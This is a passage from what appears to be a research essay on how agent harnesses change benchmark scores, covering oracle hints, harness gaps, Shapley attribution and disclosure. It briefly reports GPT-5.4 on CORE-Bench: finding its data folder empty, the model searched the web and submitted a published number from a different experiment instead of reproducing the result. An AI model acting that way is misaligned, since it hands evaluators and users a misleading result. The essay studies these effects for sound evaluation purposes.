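The names of the edited files are privileged facts because the harness took them from the answer. Jimenez and colleagues reported scores from this setting separately and called it less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files to change.

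Finding the files can explain most of the difference between the first two rows. At the prompt length where Claude 2 did best, the keyword search found all the edited files in 26% of tasks and at least one in 35%. If Claude 2 solved 4.8% of tasks when it had all the right files and no tasks otherwise, it would have scored about 1.3% with keyword search. Its actual score was slightly higher, perhaps because bugs that are easy to find by keyword are also easier to fix.

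The oracle setting also helped by leaving out irrelevant files. When Jimenez and colleagues allowed longer prompts, the search found all the edited files in 46% of tasks, but Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. Apparently, the extra irrelevant code hurt more than the extra relevant code helped.

*SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making code run faster, can still give the model the files the developer edited as context. Its other option is keyword search, so each score needs a label showing which method was used.

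Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ORACLE-SWE*, tested a wider range of hints on more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They added one fact at a time to the prompt of SWE-agent, a harness that lets the model explore freely, and told the model to trust it. Every hint raised the success rate. On two newer benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench Pro, the order from most to least helpful was:

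1. the tests that reproduce the fault, with the command to run them
2. the chain of function calls that leads to the fault, and the function calls that the correct fix adds or changes (roughly equal)
3. the location of the edit
4. the existing tests that must keep passing.

The tests at the top of the list are the ones the grader uses to check the repair, so the model could revise its patch until it passed. The function calls come partly from the developer's fix. The location of the edit, which had more than doubled Claude 2's score, was among the less helpful hints, probably because newer models in a harness with search tools can usually find the right code themselves.

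Li and colleagues also had a stronger model work out each kind of hint and pass it to a weaker one, and the hints ranked in the same order. This setup resembles harnesses that delegate searching or testing to a second model. Any gain in the weaker model's score is then partly due to the stronger model, even though the hints don't come from the answer.

### Large gaps without any hints

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs models both in benchmark-specific harnesses and in one general-purpose harness. On a small subset of SWE-bench, the specialised harness, SWE-agent, beat the general one in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce scientific papers' results from their code and data, the specialised harness won 9 of 12.

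Some of the gaps are very large. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026), which mostly uses HAL's data, lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 6% in the general harness and 54% in SWE-agent. SWE-agent provides commands designed for viewing and editing code, but no file names or fixes. In the general harness, the model has to write Python for every action. The 6% mainly shows that o4-mini worked badly in that harness, so it would be a very poor estimate of the model's ability to repair software.

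Donahue compares 64 such pairs and finds a median gap of 16 points. That probably overstates the usual effect. For the pairs taken from SWE-bench's own collection of results, Donahue uses each model's highest and lowest scores, which makes the gap as large as possible. The analysis also ignores the direction of each difference, so random variation between runs counts as a harness effect.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and programming tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher out of 100 in their best harness than in their worst. For the small model Qwen3.8-27B, the gap was 39.2 points.

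Each combination ran only once, and the best and worst of seven results will differ even if the harnesses are equally good. If a repeat run typically moved a harness's average by 1.5 points, chance alone would produce a gap of about 4 points. So the 5-point gaps are weak evidence that some harnesses are better than others. But the Nanobot harness came last with six of the ten models, which is hard to explain by chance.

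A missing file-reading tool explains part of the Qwen gap. Qwen scored 65.1 in OpenCode, which has such a tool, and 25.9 in Goose, where models have to read text files through the command line. In 261 inspected runs with Goose, Qwen made 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. Other models switched to the command line. Qwen's failed calls occurred in only 33 tasks, about 13% of those inspected, so they can explain at most a third of the gap. In some other tasks, Qwen worked out the key decisions in Goose but never wrote them down as a plan it could carry out.

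### How the harness changed the work in CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench shows how a harness can affect how a model solves a task. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors in 15 of the original tasks and shortcuts in 20, and built a corrected version with 39 tasks. They ran three models on it in CORE-Agent (the harness built for the benchmark), in OpenCode, and in the harness made by each model's developer.

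| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% (Claude Code) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% (Codex CLI) |

CORE-Agent was the best harness for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings varied across model-harness pairs, but GPT-5.4 had the same setting in CORE-Agent and Codex CLI, and its scores in those two harnesses still differed by 17 tasks.

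To find out why, Nadgir and colleagues examined the records of the runs. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 read 56% of its answers off images of charts, compared with 1% in Codex CLI. Reading charts worked 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the model had given up on the code. Agents in CORE-Agent also rewrote broken code from scratch more often. Rewrites succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 95% for direct repairs. The gap was just as large among the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that it wasn't caused by agents choosing rewrites for harder tasks.

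In one task, the result depended on how the model responded to a fault in the harness. CORE-Agent's links to the paper's data pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty, searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 ran into a similar fault in the same harness, corrected the links and reproduced the result.

Equal scores can also hide differences in which tasks a model fails. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in CORE-Agent and seven in OpenCode, but only one task was failed in both. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. Chance could also explain the result, since two harnesses that each failed seven tasks at random would share about one failure. They also note that picking the best harness for each task would give Opus 4.5 a perfect score, but the best of three attempts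 in a single harness might come close to that too. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software repair, where a Qwen model had nearly equal totals in two harnesses but on substantially different issues. Repeated runs in each harness would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

On the original version of the benchmark, Donahue lists Opus 4.5 at 42.2% in CORE-Agent and 77.8% in Claude Code, a gap of 36 points. On the corrected version, the gap is 8 points, or three tasks. Some settings may have changed along with the tasks, but it seems likely that much of the original gap came from faulty tasks rather than from Claude Code bringing out more of the model's skill.

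### Small gaps in success and a doubtful gap in tokens

Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks and found that the harness had much less effect on success. Their paper, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, is a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
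| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1 million and 1.5 million |

With the same model, success rates under any two harnesses differ by 0 to 8 percentage points. With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points, so the study can't rule out a fairly large effect. Its table of failures lists slightly fewer successes than its main results. Using those counts, the largest gap would be 10 points.

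The study's design probably also reduced the differences between harnesses. Vats and Golev gave all three nearly the same instructions, including a playbook for debugging and testing, so they were mainly comparing tools, context management and retries. Differences in advice therefore can't explain the results, but the results may understate how much the harnesses differ in normal use.

Much of the 40-fold difference in tokens is probably an accounting error. Goose's figure for Qwen works out to about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or 750 tokens a turn. A harness normally sends its instructions, its tool descriptions and the conversation so far to the model on every turn. Liu and Han measured the instructions and tool descriptions alone at 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose's count is very unlikely to include all of this.

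Other data support that suspicion. In Harness-Bench, Goose used 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode used 331,000, about a third more. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses count tokens differently and list this as a possible cause of the 40-fold ratio, but they still regard the ratio as robust. OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode, whose totals came from the same kind of record, differ by less than a factor of two.

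Harnesses can still differ a lot in cost. Liu and Han calculated the costs of three harnesses from token records and list prices. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable improvement in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive cost less than 10% more than the cheapest.

### Results on current models

Recent experiments mostly find that a minimal harness is enough for strong models. Liu and Han report that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, 38 with OpenCode, and 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code. Claude Code showed no visible advantage, even though Anthropic develops both it and the model.

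*SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark about software for running language models, found the same with 53 tasks and three runs per harness. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 75.5% of attempts with mini-SWE-agent and 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 5 also succeeded in 75.5% of attempts with mini-SWE-agent, but 69.8% with Claude Code.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on longer work, chains of successive requests to change the same project. It ran four models in mini-SWE-agent and three other harnesses, and no model completed more chains in another harness than in mini-SWE-agent. The shortfall ranged from zero for GPT-5.6 in OpenHands to 29 points for GLM-5.3-Flash in Codex CLI. GLM-5.3-Flash also broke working features in 36% to 62% of cases in the harnesses with more tools, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent.

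These results weaken the assumption that a model performs best in its developer's own harness. They also support comparing models in one simple harness, as CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* does with a harness that offers only a command line. But a shared harness can still favor one model over another. If Nadgir and colleagues had used only CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 would have looked far worse than Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher when each model ran in its developer's harness.

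### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

This is plausible because developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design. A model that has learned to test its patches gains little from a harness that forces it to do so.

Harness-Bench gives the best evidence that stronger models are less sensitive to the harness. Among its ten models, those with higher average scores tended to show smaller differences between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen). The pattern is weaker for tasks completed in full. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, but its rate of full completion varied by 9 points between harnesses.

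In Donahue's collection, the gap between harnesses instead grew slightly with the model's general ability, by 0.24 points for each point on an index of intelligence. But the newest models in the collection date from October 2025, and many of the comparisons involve HAL's general harness, which seems to have suited some models badly.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring gaps in percentage points. If a better harness tripled the odds of success for every model, a weak model would go from 5% to 14%, a middling one from 50% to 75%, and a strong one from 95% to 98%. The percentage-point gap between harnesses would first grow and then shrink as models improved, even though the effect on the odds stayed the same. Dependence on the harness can therefore appear to grow on a benchmark that is hard for its models and shrink on an easy one.

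A ceiling effect can't explain everything. Opus 5.5 left about eight of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks unsolved in every harness, so a better harness had room to show an advantage. The models in Harness-Bench were also mostly well below the maximum score. The strongest models therefore probably depend less now on which well-built coding harness they use. But even a strong model can do badly in a harness that doesn't suit it, as GPT-5.4 did when it scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent.

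Gundlach, Brown and colleagues disagree and expect harnesses to matter at least as much in the future as they do now. They analysed HAL's results for 18 models, using log odds to avoid the problem with percentage points. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Adding the harness's identity then improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity did. In some cases, a different harness gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

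That estimate applies to performance at a given cost, not to accuracy alone. Stronger models usually cost more, so adjusting for cost first also removes some of the difference between models. HAL's data also mostly compare one general harness with specialised ones, which Gundlach and colleagues describe as a limitation. If the general harness is unusually poor, harnesses will seem more important than they would in a comparison of good ones. The result is good evidence that the choice of harness mattered a great deal within HAL, but it is little evidence about the choice between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent for a current model.

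### Why a gap doesn't reveal its cause

A harness can raise a model's score by giving it information about the solution or by helping it make better use of what it finds. The two effects can be similar in size.

| Difference between harnesses | Did it require knowledge of the answer? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files instead of keyword search (Claude 2) | Yes | 1.96% to 4.8% |
| Better context management when space is tight | No | 43 to 72 of 169 tasks |
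| Not continuing replies cut off by a length limit (Qwen3.8-27B) | No | Probably much of an 8 to 9 point loss |

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes the experiment in the second row, in which Lewis kept the model and tasks the same and changed only how the harness managed a small context window. The success rate rose by 17 percentage points, although the harness gave the model no information about the bugs. The third row is Liu and Han's explanation for OpenCode's poor results with one model. When they raised the length limit on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts. This increase supports their explanation but could be due to chance.

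If a model scores 45% in one harness and 55% in another, the better harness may have given it a hint, in which case the 55% overstates what the model can do alone. Or the worse harness may have lost the model's work, in which case the 45% understates what it can do. We can't tell which happened from the scores alone.

The most direct way to find out whether a harness supplies the strategy is to read its code and prompts. An evaluator can check whether someone could have written them before the answer to the task existed. Keyword search and automatic retries pass this check, but a list of the files the developer edited does not. General advice, such as reproducing a fault before editing, also passes, but with it the model no longer has to make a decision that a debugging test might be meant to measure. CORE-Agent's prompts give this kind of advice, since they direct the model specifically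 towards reproducing papers.

It also helps to count the runs that never produced a usable answer. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, *When Agents Fail* reports this count separately from success. With 180 attempts each in Codex CLI, a Qwen model produced a gradable patch 106 more times than Kimi did. A low success rate for Kimi in that harness would therefore be weak evidence of the quality of its repairs. Comparing only the completed attempts wouldn't be entirely fair either, because Kimi might have completed the easier tasks.

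Ablations give stronger evidence. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, then its command line, and also tried a year-old version. Each time, Claude Opus 5 solved as many of the 45 hard problems as usual, give or take one. Those parts evidently contributed little to its score, presumably because the model could do the same work with the remaining tools.

Even a harness that only manages context can determine what the model knows. Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 inspected runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, the harness had replaced tool results with a notice about saving space before the model had seen them. In one repair task, the model kept rereading small pieces of code and didn't start writing a fix until its 46th request. Fixing this fault would give the model more information about the bug, but only information it had already asked for.

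## How to divide a score between model and harness

One model's scores in two harnesses can't show whether the higher-scoring harness gave the model a hint or the lower-scoring one lost the model's work. An evaluator who runs the same tasks with the model alone, the harness alone, both, and neither can at least work out how many points each part added. That answer still depends on choices that a single percentage doesn't show.

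### The arithmetic of four runs

Let N be the score with neither, M with the model alone, H with the harness alone and B with both. Then

effect of the model alone = M − N

effect of the harness alone = H − N

interaction = B − M − H + N.

The interaction is the joint gain, B − N, minus the two separate gains. It is positive when the model and harness depend on each other, as with a notebook that is useless until a model writes in it, and negative when their contributions overlap.

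If the interaction isn't zero, the credit for each part depends on which one comes first. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953, which *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) applies to loan-loss forecasts. Each part gets its average contribution over all possible orders. Two parts have only two orders, so

model's share = ½ [(M − N) + (B − H)]

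harness's share = ½ [(H − N) + (B − M)].

The shares always add up to B − N, and a part that never changes the score gets nothing.

Li and colleagues list three of the four runs for PokerSkill, the harness built around an expert rulebook. The program that folds every hand, which Provost and colleagues ran against the same opponent, can serve as the fourth run, "neither".

| mbb/hand | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
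|---|---|---|
| Neither (always folds) | −646 | −646 |
| Model alone | −132 | −204 |
| Harness alone | −132 | −132 |
| Both | −57 | −80 |
| Effect of the model alone | 514 | 442 |
| Effect of the harness alone | 514 | 514 |
| Effect of both | 589 | 566 |
| Interaction | −439 | −390 |
| Model's Shapley share | 294.5 | 247 |
| Harness's Shapley share | 294.5 | 319 |

If GPT-5.5 is added first, it gets 514 of the 589 points and the harness gets 75. If the harness is added first, the two figures swap. The Shapley value averages each part's points over the two orders, so each gets 294.5.

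The large negative interaction means that the model and the rulebook largely substitute for each other. Either one alone avoids most of the losses that come from folding every hand, so adding the other helps much less. But the opponent's strength made a large negative interaction almost inevitable. If the two effects had added up, GPT-5.5 with the rules would have won 382 mbb/hand against a program that nobody can expect to beat by much. If breaking even is the best possible result, the interaction can't be higher than −382 mbb/hand.

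Proportions give a fairer idea of the overlap. Each part alone cuts the loss from always folding by about 80%. If adding the second part also cut the remaining loss by 80%, the pair would lose 27 mbb/hand. The actual loss of 57 mbb/hand suggests that the two overlap, but the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

The Shapley share also doesn't predict the effect of removing the model. GPT-5.5's share is 294.5 mbb/hand, but the system would do only 75 mbb/hand worse without it. The share is lower than the model's effect alone and higher than the loss from removing it because the formula splits the interaction equally between model and harness. An equal split is a reasonable convention, but the experiment can't show that it is the right one. A report that gives Shapley shares should therefore also give the interaction, or preferably all four scores.

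### Why a percentage needs its baseline

For Opus 4.6, the harness's share is 319 of 566 points, or 56%. If random play (−2,849 mbb/hand) is used as the "neither" score, the harness's share is 1,420.5 of 2,769 points, or 51%, even though the model and the harness are the same.

The gap between the two shares always equals H − M, which here is 72 mbb/hand. A worse baseline adds the same number of points to both shares, so the gap becomes a smaller part of the total, and almost any harness can appear to deserve close to half of the credit if the baseline is bad enough. The 72-point gap is also only about 1.5 standard errors, so even the conclusion that the harness contributed more than Opus 4.6 is uncertain.

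No trivial rule is the obvious choice for the "neither" baseline. Always folding is probably the most useful one for poker because it lost the least of the trivial rules Provost and colleagues tried. Betting everything on every hand lost 3,806 mbb/hand, even more than random play. The split also depends on the rule that chooses actions in the harness-only run. If a better way of choosing from PokerSkill's list of actions lost 100 mbb/hand instead of 132, 16 points of the score would move from the model's share to the harness's.

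The same method works for a harness with many components, but the number of runs doubles with each added component. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for five components of a harness by testing all 32 combinations. It also reports 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set of components than to a smaller one. A developer who adds the most helpful component first, then the next most helpful, can therefore miss the best combination. Interference between components also reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so the credit for a component may not carry over to another model.

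### Many models in many harnesses

Four runs cover one model in one harness. To find out whether models or harnesses generally affect scores more, evaluators can run several models in several harnesses, then compare how much scores vary between models with how much they vary between harnesses. Zhang and colleagues did this in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, using three closely ranked models and 100 programming tasks.

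| Tasks solved | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of these nine scores is the sum of three parts:

total variance = variance between model averages + variance between harness averages + interaction.

The harness averages account for 88% of the variance, the model averages for 3%, and the interaction for 9%. Zhang and colleagues report that, on average across the grid, a model's scores varied 7.8 times as much across harnesses as a harness's scores did across models.

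Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran three models in two harnesses more than 25,000 times on Corral, their set of test environments, which covers eight scientific domains including molecular simulation, circuit inference and identifying unknown ions. They also used separate diagnostic questions to estimate each model's reasoning ability in each domain. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, and the harness accounted for 1.5%.

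The Corral study tested models of very different ability, including GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Its two harnesses were similar: both format a prompt, carry out the model's tool calls and add the results to the conversation. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, chose similar models and deliberately different harnesses.

Small changes to the published grid show how much this matters.

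| Grid | Harness variance divided by model variance |
|---|---|
| As published | 7.8 |
| Without the minimal harness | 3.3 |
| With an imaginary fourth model, 20 points below average in every harness | 0.23 |

One weak model is enough to reverse the conclusion, so we can say whether the harness matters more than the model only for a stated set of models and harnesses.

Another Corral experiment shows why the 1.5% can't apply to harnesses in general. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents parts of earlier successful runs, including the tool calls, results and reasoning. In a machine-learning domain, one or two successful steps were enough to beat the usual score. In tasks that involved identifying a molecule or an ion, scores rose only if the agents received nearly the whole solution. Evidently, a harness that supplies most of the answer can make a large difference, even to models that gain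 nothing from a different prompt format. This also weakens their conclusion that better harnesses can't repair the agents' reasoning, since neither harness they tested did much to check that reasoning.

### Does the ranking survive a change of harness?

A harness could raise every model's score by 10 points without affecting a comparison between them. The interaction between model and harness matters for a leaderboard because it can change the order of the models. Zhang and colleagues check whether two models finish in the same order in two harnesses, and count six reversals in nine such comparisons. Six is the maximum possible with three harnesses, but three equally good models would average 4.5 reversals by chance, and these models were chosen for being nearly equal. Two of the six reversals also depend on Kimi's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, which is a difference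 of one success in 200 attempts.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied the same problem with much more data. Their main source was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. For each benchmark, they estimated how closely two harnesses' rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

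Agreement ranged from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. The intervals are wide because the leaderboard used only two or three harnesses per benchmark, but they don't overlap, so it is reasonable to conclude that the choice of harness affects rankings much more on some benchmarks than on others.

Harnesses can disagree about a particular pair of models even on CORE-Bench Hard, where overall agreement is high. On the corrected version of that benchmark, GPT-5.4 finished far behind Claude Opus 4.6 in one harness but slightly ahead when each model ran in its own developer's harness. The 0.852 comes from 34 models of very different strength, and most harnesses rank a strong model above a weak one. Agreement among only the best few models could be much lower. Hardy and colleagues therefore recommend estimating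 reliability again whenever the set of competing models changes.

Adding tasks barely helps when the harness is the problem. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark would still be at most

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / number of harnesses),

where the interaction variance measures how much particular models benefit from particular harnesses. If the two variances are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.50 with one harness, 0.67 with two or 0.80 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the Online-Mind2Web ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. The same data ranked complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, with a reliability of at least 0.935 on every benchmark. A leaderboard can thus be an excellent guide to which system to use and a poor guide to which model is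 better.

Across all nine benchmarks, the study found no clear sign that models varied more than harnesses, or the reverse. This is probably the best available estimate for a broad mix of models, but many of the comparisons involve the leaderboard's general-purpose harness, which suited some models badly.

### The argument for disclosing the harness

Zhang and colleagues use their grid to support the broader argument that scores on long tasks are not valid for comparing models unless evaluators disclose the harness. The argument starts from the fact that a model and a harness produce every score together.

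They then argue that on long tasks, reliability mostly comes from the harness. A model gets only the part of the situation that the harness puts in the prompt, and keeps only what the harness passes back to it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but in their view the response to a mistake depends on the harness and doesn't improve with the model. That claim is too strong, because two models in the same harness recovered differently from the same error. When CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder, Opus 4.6 repaired them, while GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result.

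The next claim, an empirical one, is that harnesses often matter at least as much as models when the models have comparable ability. The grid supports this, but partly because its models were so similar. Zhang and colleagues say that a grid in which scores varied more across models than across harnesses would refute the claim, but a defender could always reply that the models in such a grid weren't comparable. They acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability and that the leaderboard scores they used to choose the models also depend on the harness.

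The conclusion requires only that a change of harness can move a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models. Zhang and colleagues cite a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard on which the top six models were within 4.9 points in one shared harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. A reader who saw only the higher score could easily overestimate the model's lead, even if harnesses matter less than models on average.

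Disclosure lets a reader see that two scores came from different harnesses, but it doesn't make them comparable. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask evaluators either to use one harness for every model or to vary the harness systematically. Using one harness gives a clear ranking, but only for that harness. For the second option, they require at least two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, limits and grader. Cost is a weak excuse for skipping this in coding, since their whole grid of 1,800 attempts cost about $216. It is a better excuse in poker, where a single bare run of GPT-5.4 cost Provost and colleagues $1,915.

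### Removing help in steps

A grid of finished harnesses shows that they differ, but not which decisions each one handles for the model. To find out, an evaluator can start with a harness that does nearly everything and return decisions to the model in stages. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, by Zhang and colleagues (a different team), does this with ComtradeBench, the trade-data benchmark.

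| Level | What the harness does | What the model decides | What the level revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries, fetches every page, removes duplicates and submits | Only how to fill in a template | Models submit identical data |
| L1 | Fetches pages and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error | No model ever skips |
| L2 | Provides the tools | Everything | Scores from 0 to 0.974 |

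The models differed widely at L2, but a model could fail there either because it handled errors badly or because it couldn't write out a long file. The L1 results helped to separate these causes. For example, Llama-3.3-70B got most of the records at L1 but none at L2.

L1 was also meant to test one decision in isolation, but it failed because the models never chose to skip in 120 episodes. A decision can distinguish models only if they make different choices and those choices lead to different results. More episodes wouldn't have helped. The team recommends checking beforehand whether the choice affects the score by running simple rules such as "always retry" and "always skip". If these rules get the same score, the decision isn't worth testing.

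The same check would be useful in poker. An evaluator could first remove PokerSkill's list of permitted actions, then the betting budgets, then the description of the hand, and run a simple rule at each stage where possible. A large drop in score after the first step would show that the model had depended on the restriction, while a large drop after the last would suggest that it had trouble reading the cards.

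The order of the steps affects the result, for the same reason that it affects the split between model and harness. The experiment with Ghost in the Minecraft added recipes after feedback and before memory, so the gain from recipes is their value to an agent that already had feedback. Five kinds of help can be added in 120 orders, and evaluators can usually test only one. The gain at each step then shouldn't be read as that component's share of the score.

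Repeated runs at each level can also reveal differences that don't show in an average. At L2, GPT-4o had the fifth-best average but scored zero in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. At L0, the harness had masked such failures for both models.

### Supplying false information

Deleting a statistic from the prompt is a crude test because it removes words as well as information. A better test changes the content but keeps the prompt's form. On PokerBattle.ai, for example, an evaluator could show a model Llama's true VPIP of 64.5%, a cautious player's figure under Llama's name, or a meaningless sentence of the same length. If the model made the same decisions in all three cases, the statistic would have contributed nothing. If the model treated Llama as a cautious player when shown the false figure, it must have relied on the number.

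In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) ran a test of this kind in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. At each of 1,590 decisions, a model rated four possible actions, each with a note about what would happen next. A planning program worked out which action was actually best.

| Note beside each action | Llama-8B correct | Qwen-27B correct | Gemma-31B correct |
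|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| True outcome | 78.7% | 93.8% | 93.3% |
| True outcomes shuffled among the actions | 56.2% | 74.5% | 74.2% |
| Success and failure reversed | 57.9% | 77.8% | 75.5% |
| Filler text | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

Filler made almost no difference, so the improvement with true notes came from their content, not from the extra text. The models' own predictions also made almost no difference, which suggests they contained little the models weren't already using.

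Over whole games, however, Qwen-27B's success rate rose from 81.3% to 90.3% when it wrote a prediction for each action, although most of the objects it expected to find weren't there. Notes that only repeated the model's earlier observations raised the rate to 87.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that the predictions helped mainly by making the model's existing knowledge available when it chose an action. The harness deserves credit for prompting the model at the right moment, but it didn't supply the knowledge. An evaluator who tested only single decisions would have missed this benefit.

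Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, ran a test closer to scrambling a poker opponent's statistics. They used a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which each player chooses one of two actions. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs with known beliefs about what GPT-5.4 would do next, so the researchers could give the model the opponent's true belief, a shuffled one or the model's own estimate.

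GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of 54 decisions when it used its own estimates of the opponent's beliefs, and in 52 when it was given the true beliefs. Its expected loss from poor choices was 0.30 points per round lower with true beliefs than with shuffled ones (95% interval 0.20 to 0.39), in a game where each round is worth one point. In a separate experiment, its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess. GPT-5.4 was therefore good at using information about its opponent but poor at working it out, and a harness that supplies such information would hide that weakness. The 54 decisions came from only six matches of a very simple game, so the size of the effect may not carry over to poker.

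A player with no other evidence should believe the statistic it is given, so relying on it isn't a fault in itself. A more demanding test would also give the model the full record of past hands, so that it could notice when the statistic contradicts the record. This would distinguish models that can read an opponent for themselves from models that follow a false figure without checking it.

The loss from false information also doesn't measure how much the true information helped. In Chen and Chen's experiment, Gemma's score rose 8 points with true notes and fell 11 with shuffled ones. An evaluator needs a run without the information to measure the gain, and a run with false information to confirm that the content caused it.

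These tests may also show that a model ignores some of the help. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) gave agents shuffled, irrelevant or meaningless versions of their past experience. The agents relied strongly on raw records of earlier attempts but inconsistently on condensed summaries. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a page of strategic advice improved a score just because it was in the prompt.

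### What to disclose

Zhang and colleagues' disclosure paper proposes a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution limits, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card includes details such as the time limit, the retry policy, the method for shortening long conversations and whether the harness checks the model's output. These details would explain many of the differences between coding harnesses.

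The card is less useful for games because it has no heading for strategic help. A poker developer could fill in every field accurately without mentioning that the harness calculates equity or recommends a fold. Game evaluations need several additional entries.

| What to disclose | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Every fact the harness computes or reveals, and whether a player could have observed it | Which calculations and searches the model didn't have to do |
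| The full text of any advice, and who or what produced it | Whether an expert or a solver supplied part of the strategy |
| How often the harness removed legal actions, and how often it left only one | How many decisions the model actually made |
| The tasks or games that developers used while refining the harness | Whether the harness may contain solutions to the test |
| The scores of all four runs, with the rule used in each run without a model | How much the model added to the harness, and the reverse |
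| The number of runs and a margin of error, labelled as a standard error or a 95% interval | Whether the differences could be due to chance |

If four runs are too expensive, the harness-only baseline is usually the best one to add to the ordinary test. It costs little because it needs no model, and it shows whether the harness alone could have produced the score.

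## When a harness should count as part of what is measured

Whether an evaluator needs these extra runs depends on what the score is for. In their disclosure paper, Zhang and colleagues note that readers take an agent's score as a fact about the model, about progress in the field, or about the agent they plan to deploy. They argue that only the last reading is well defined. Scores are also used in safety decisions, which depend on what people could do with a model in harnesses the evaluator may never have tried.

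### Three uses of a score

| Who uses the score | What they need to know | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer | How well the whole system will do the buyer's work, and at what cost | The harness the buyer will actually use, on similar tasks |
| A researcher comparing models | What each model contributes | The same harnesses for every model, with no help on the decisions under test |
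| A risk assessor | What a capable user could achieve with the model | The best harness such a user could obtain, and a large budget |

A buyer has no reason to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. If a solver makes most of an agent's decisions, the agent is just as useful, provided that the solver will also be there when the buyer uses the agent. Token use and waiting time also matter, and Vats and Golev recommend choosing a combination of model and harness by its success rate within a limit on both.

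A risk assessor needs strong elicitation, meaning a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance with prompts, tools and other aids, because when a model fails in one setup, a user with a better harness might still succeed. A success shows that at least one setup can do the task.

### The case for testing model and harness together

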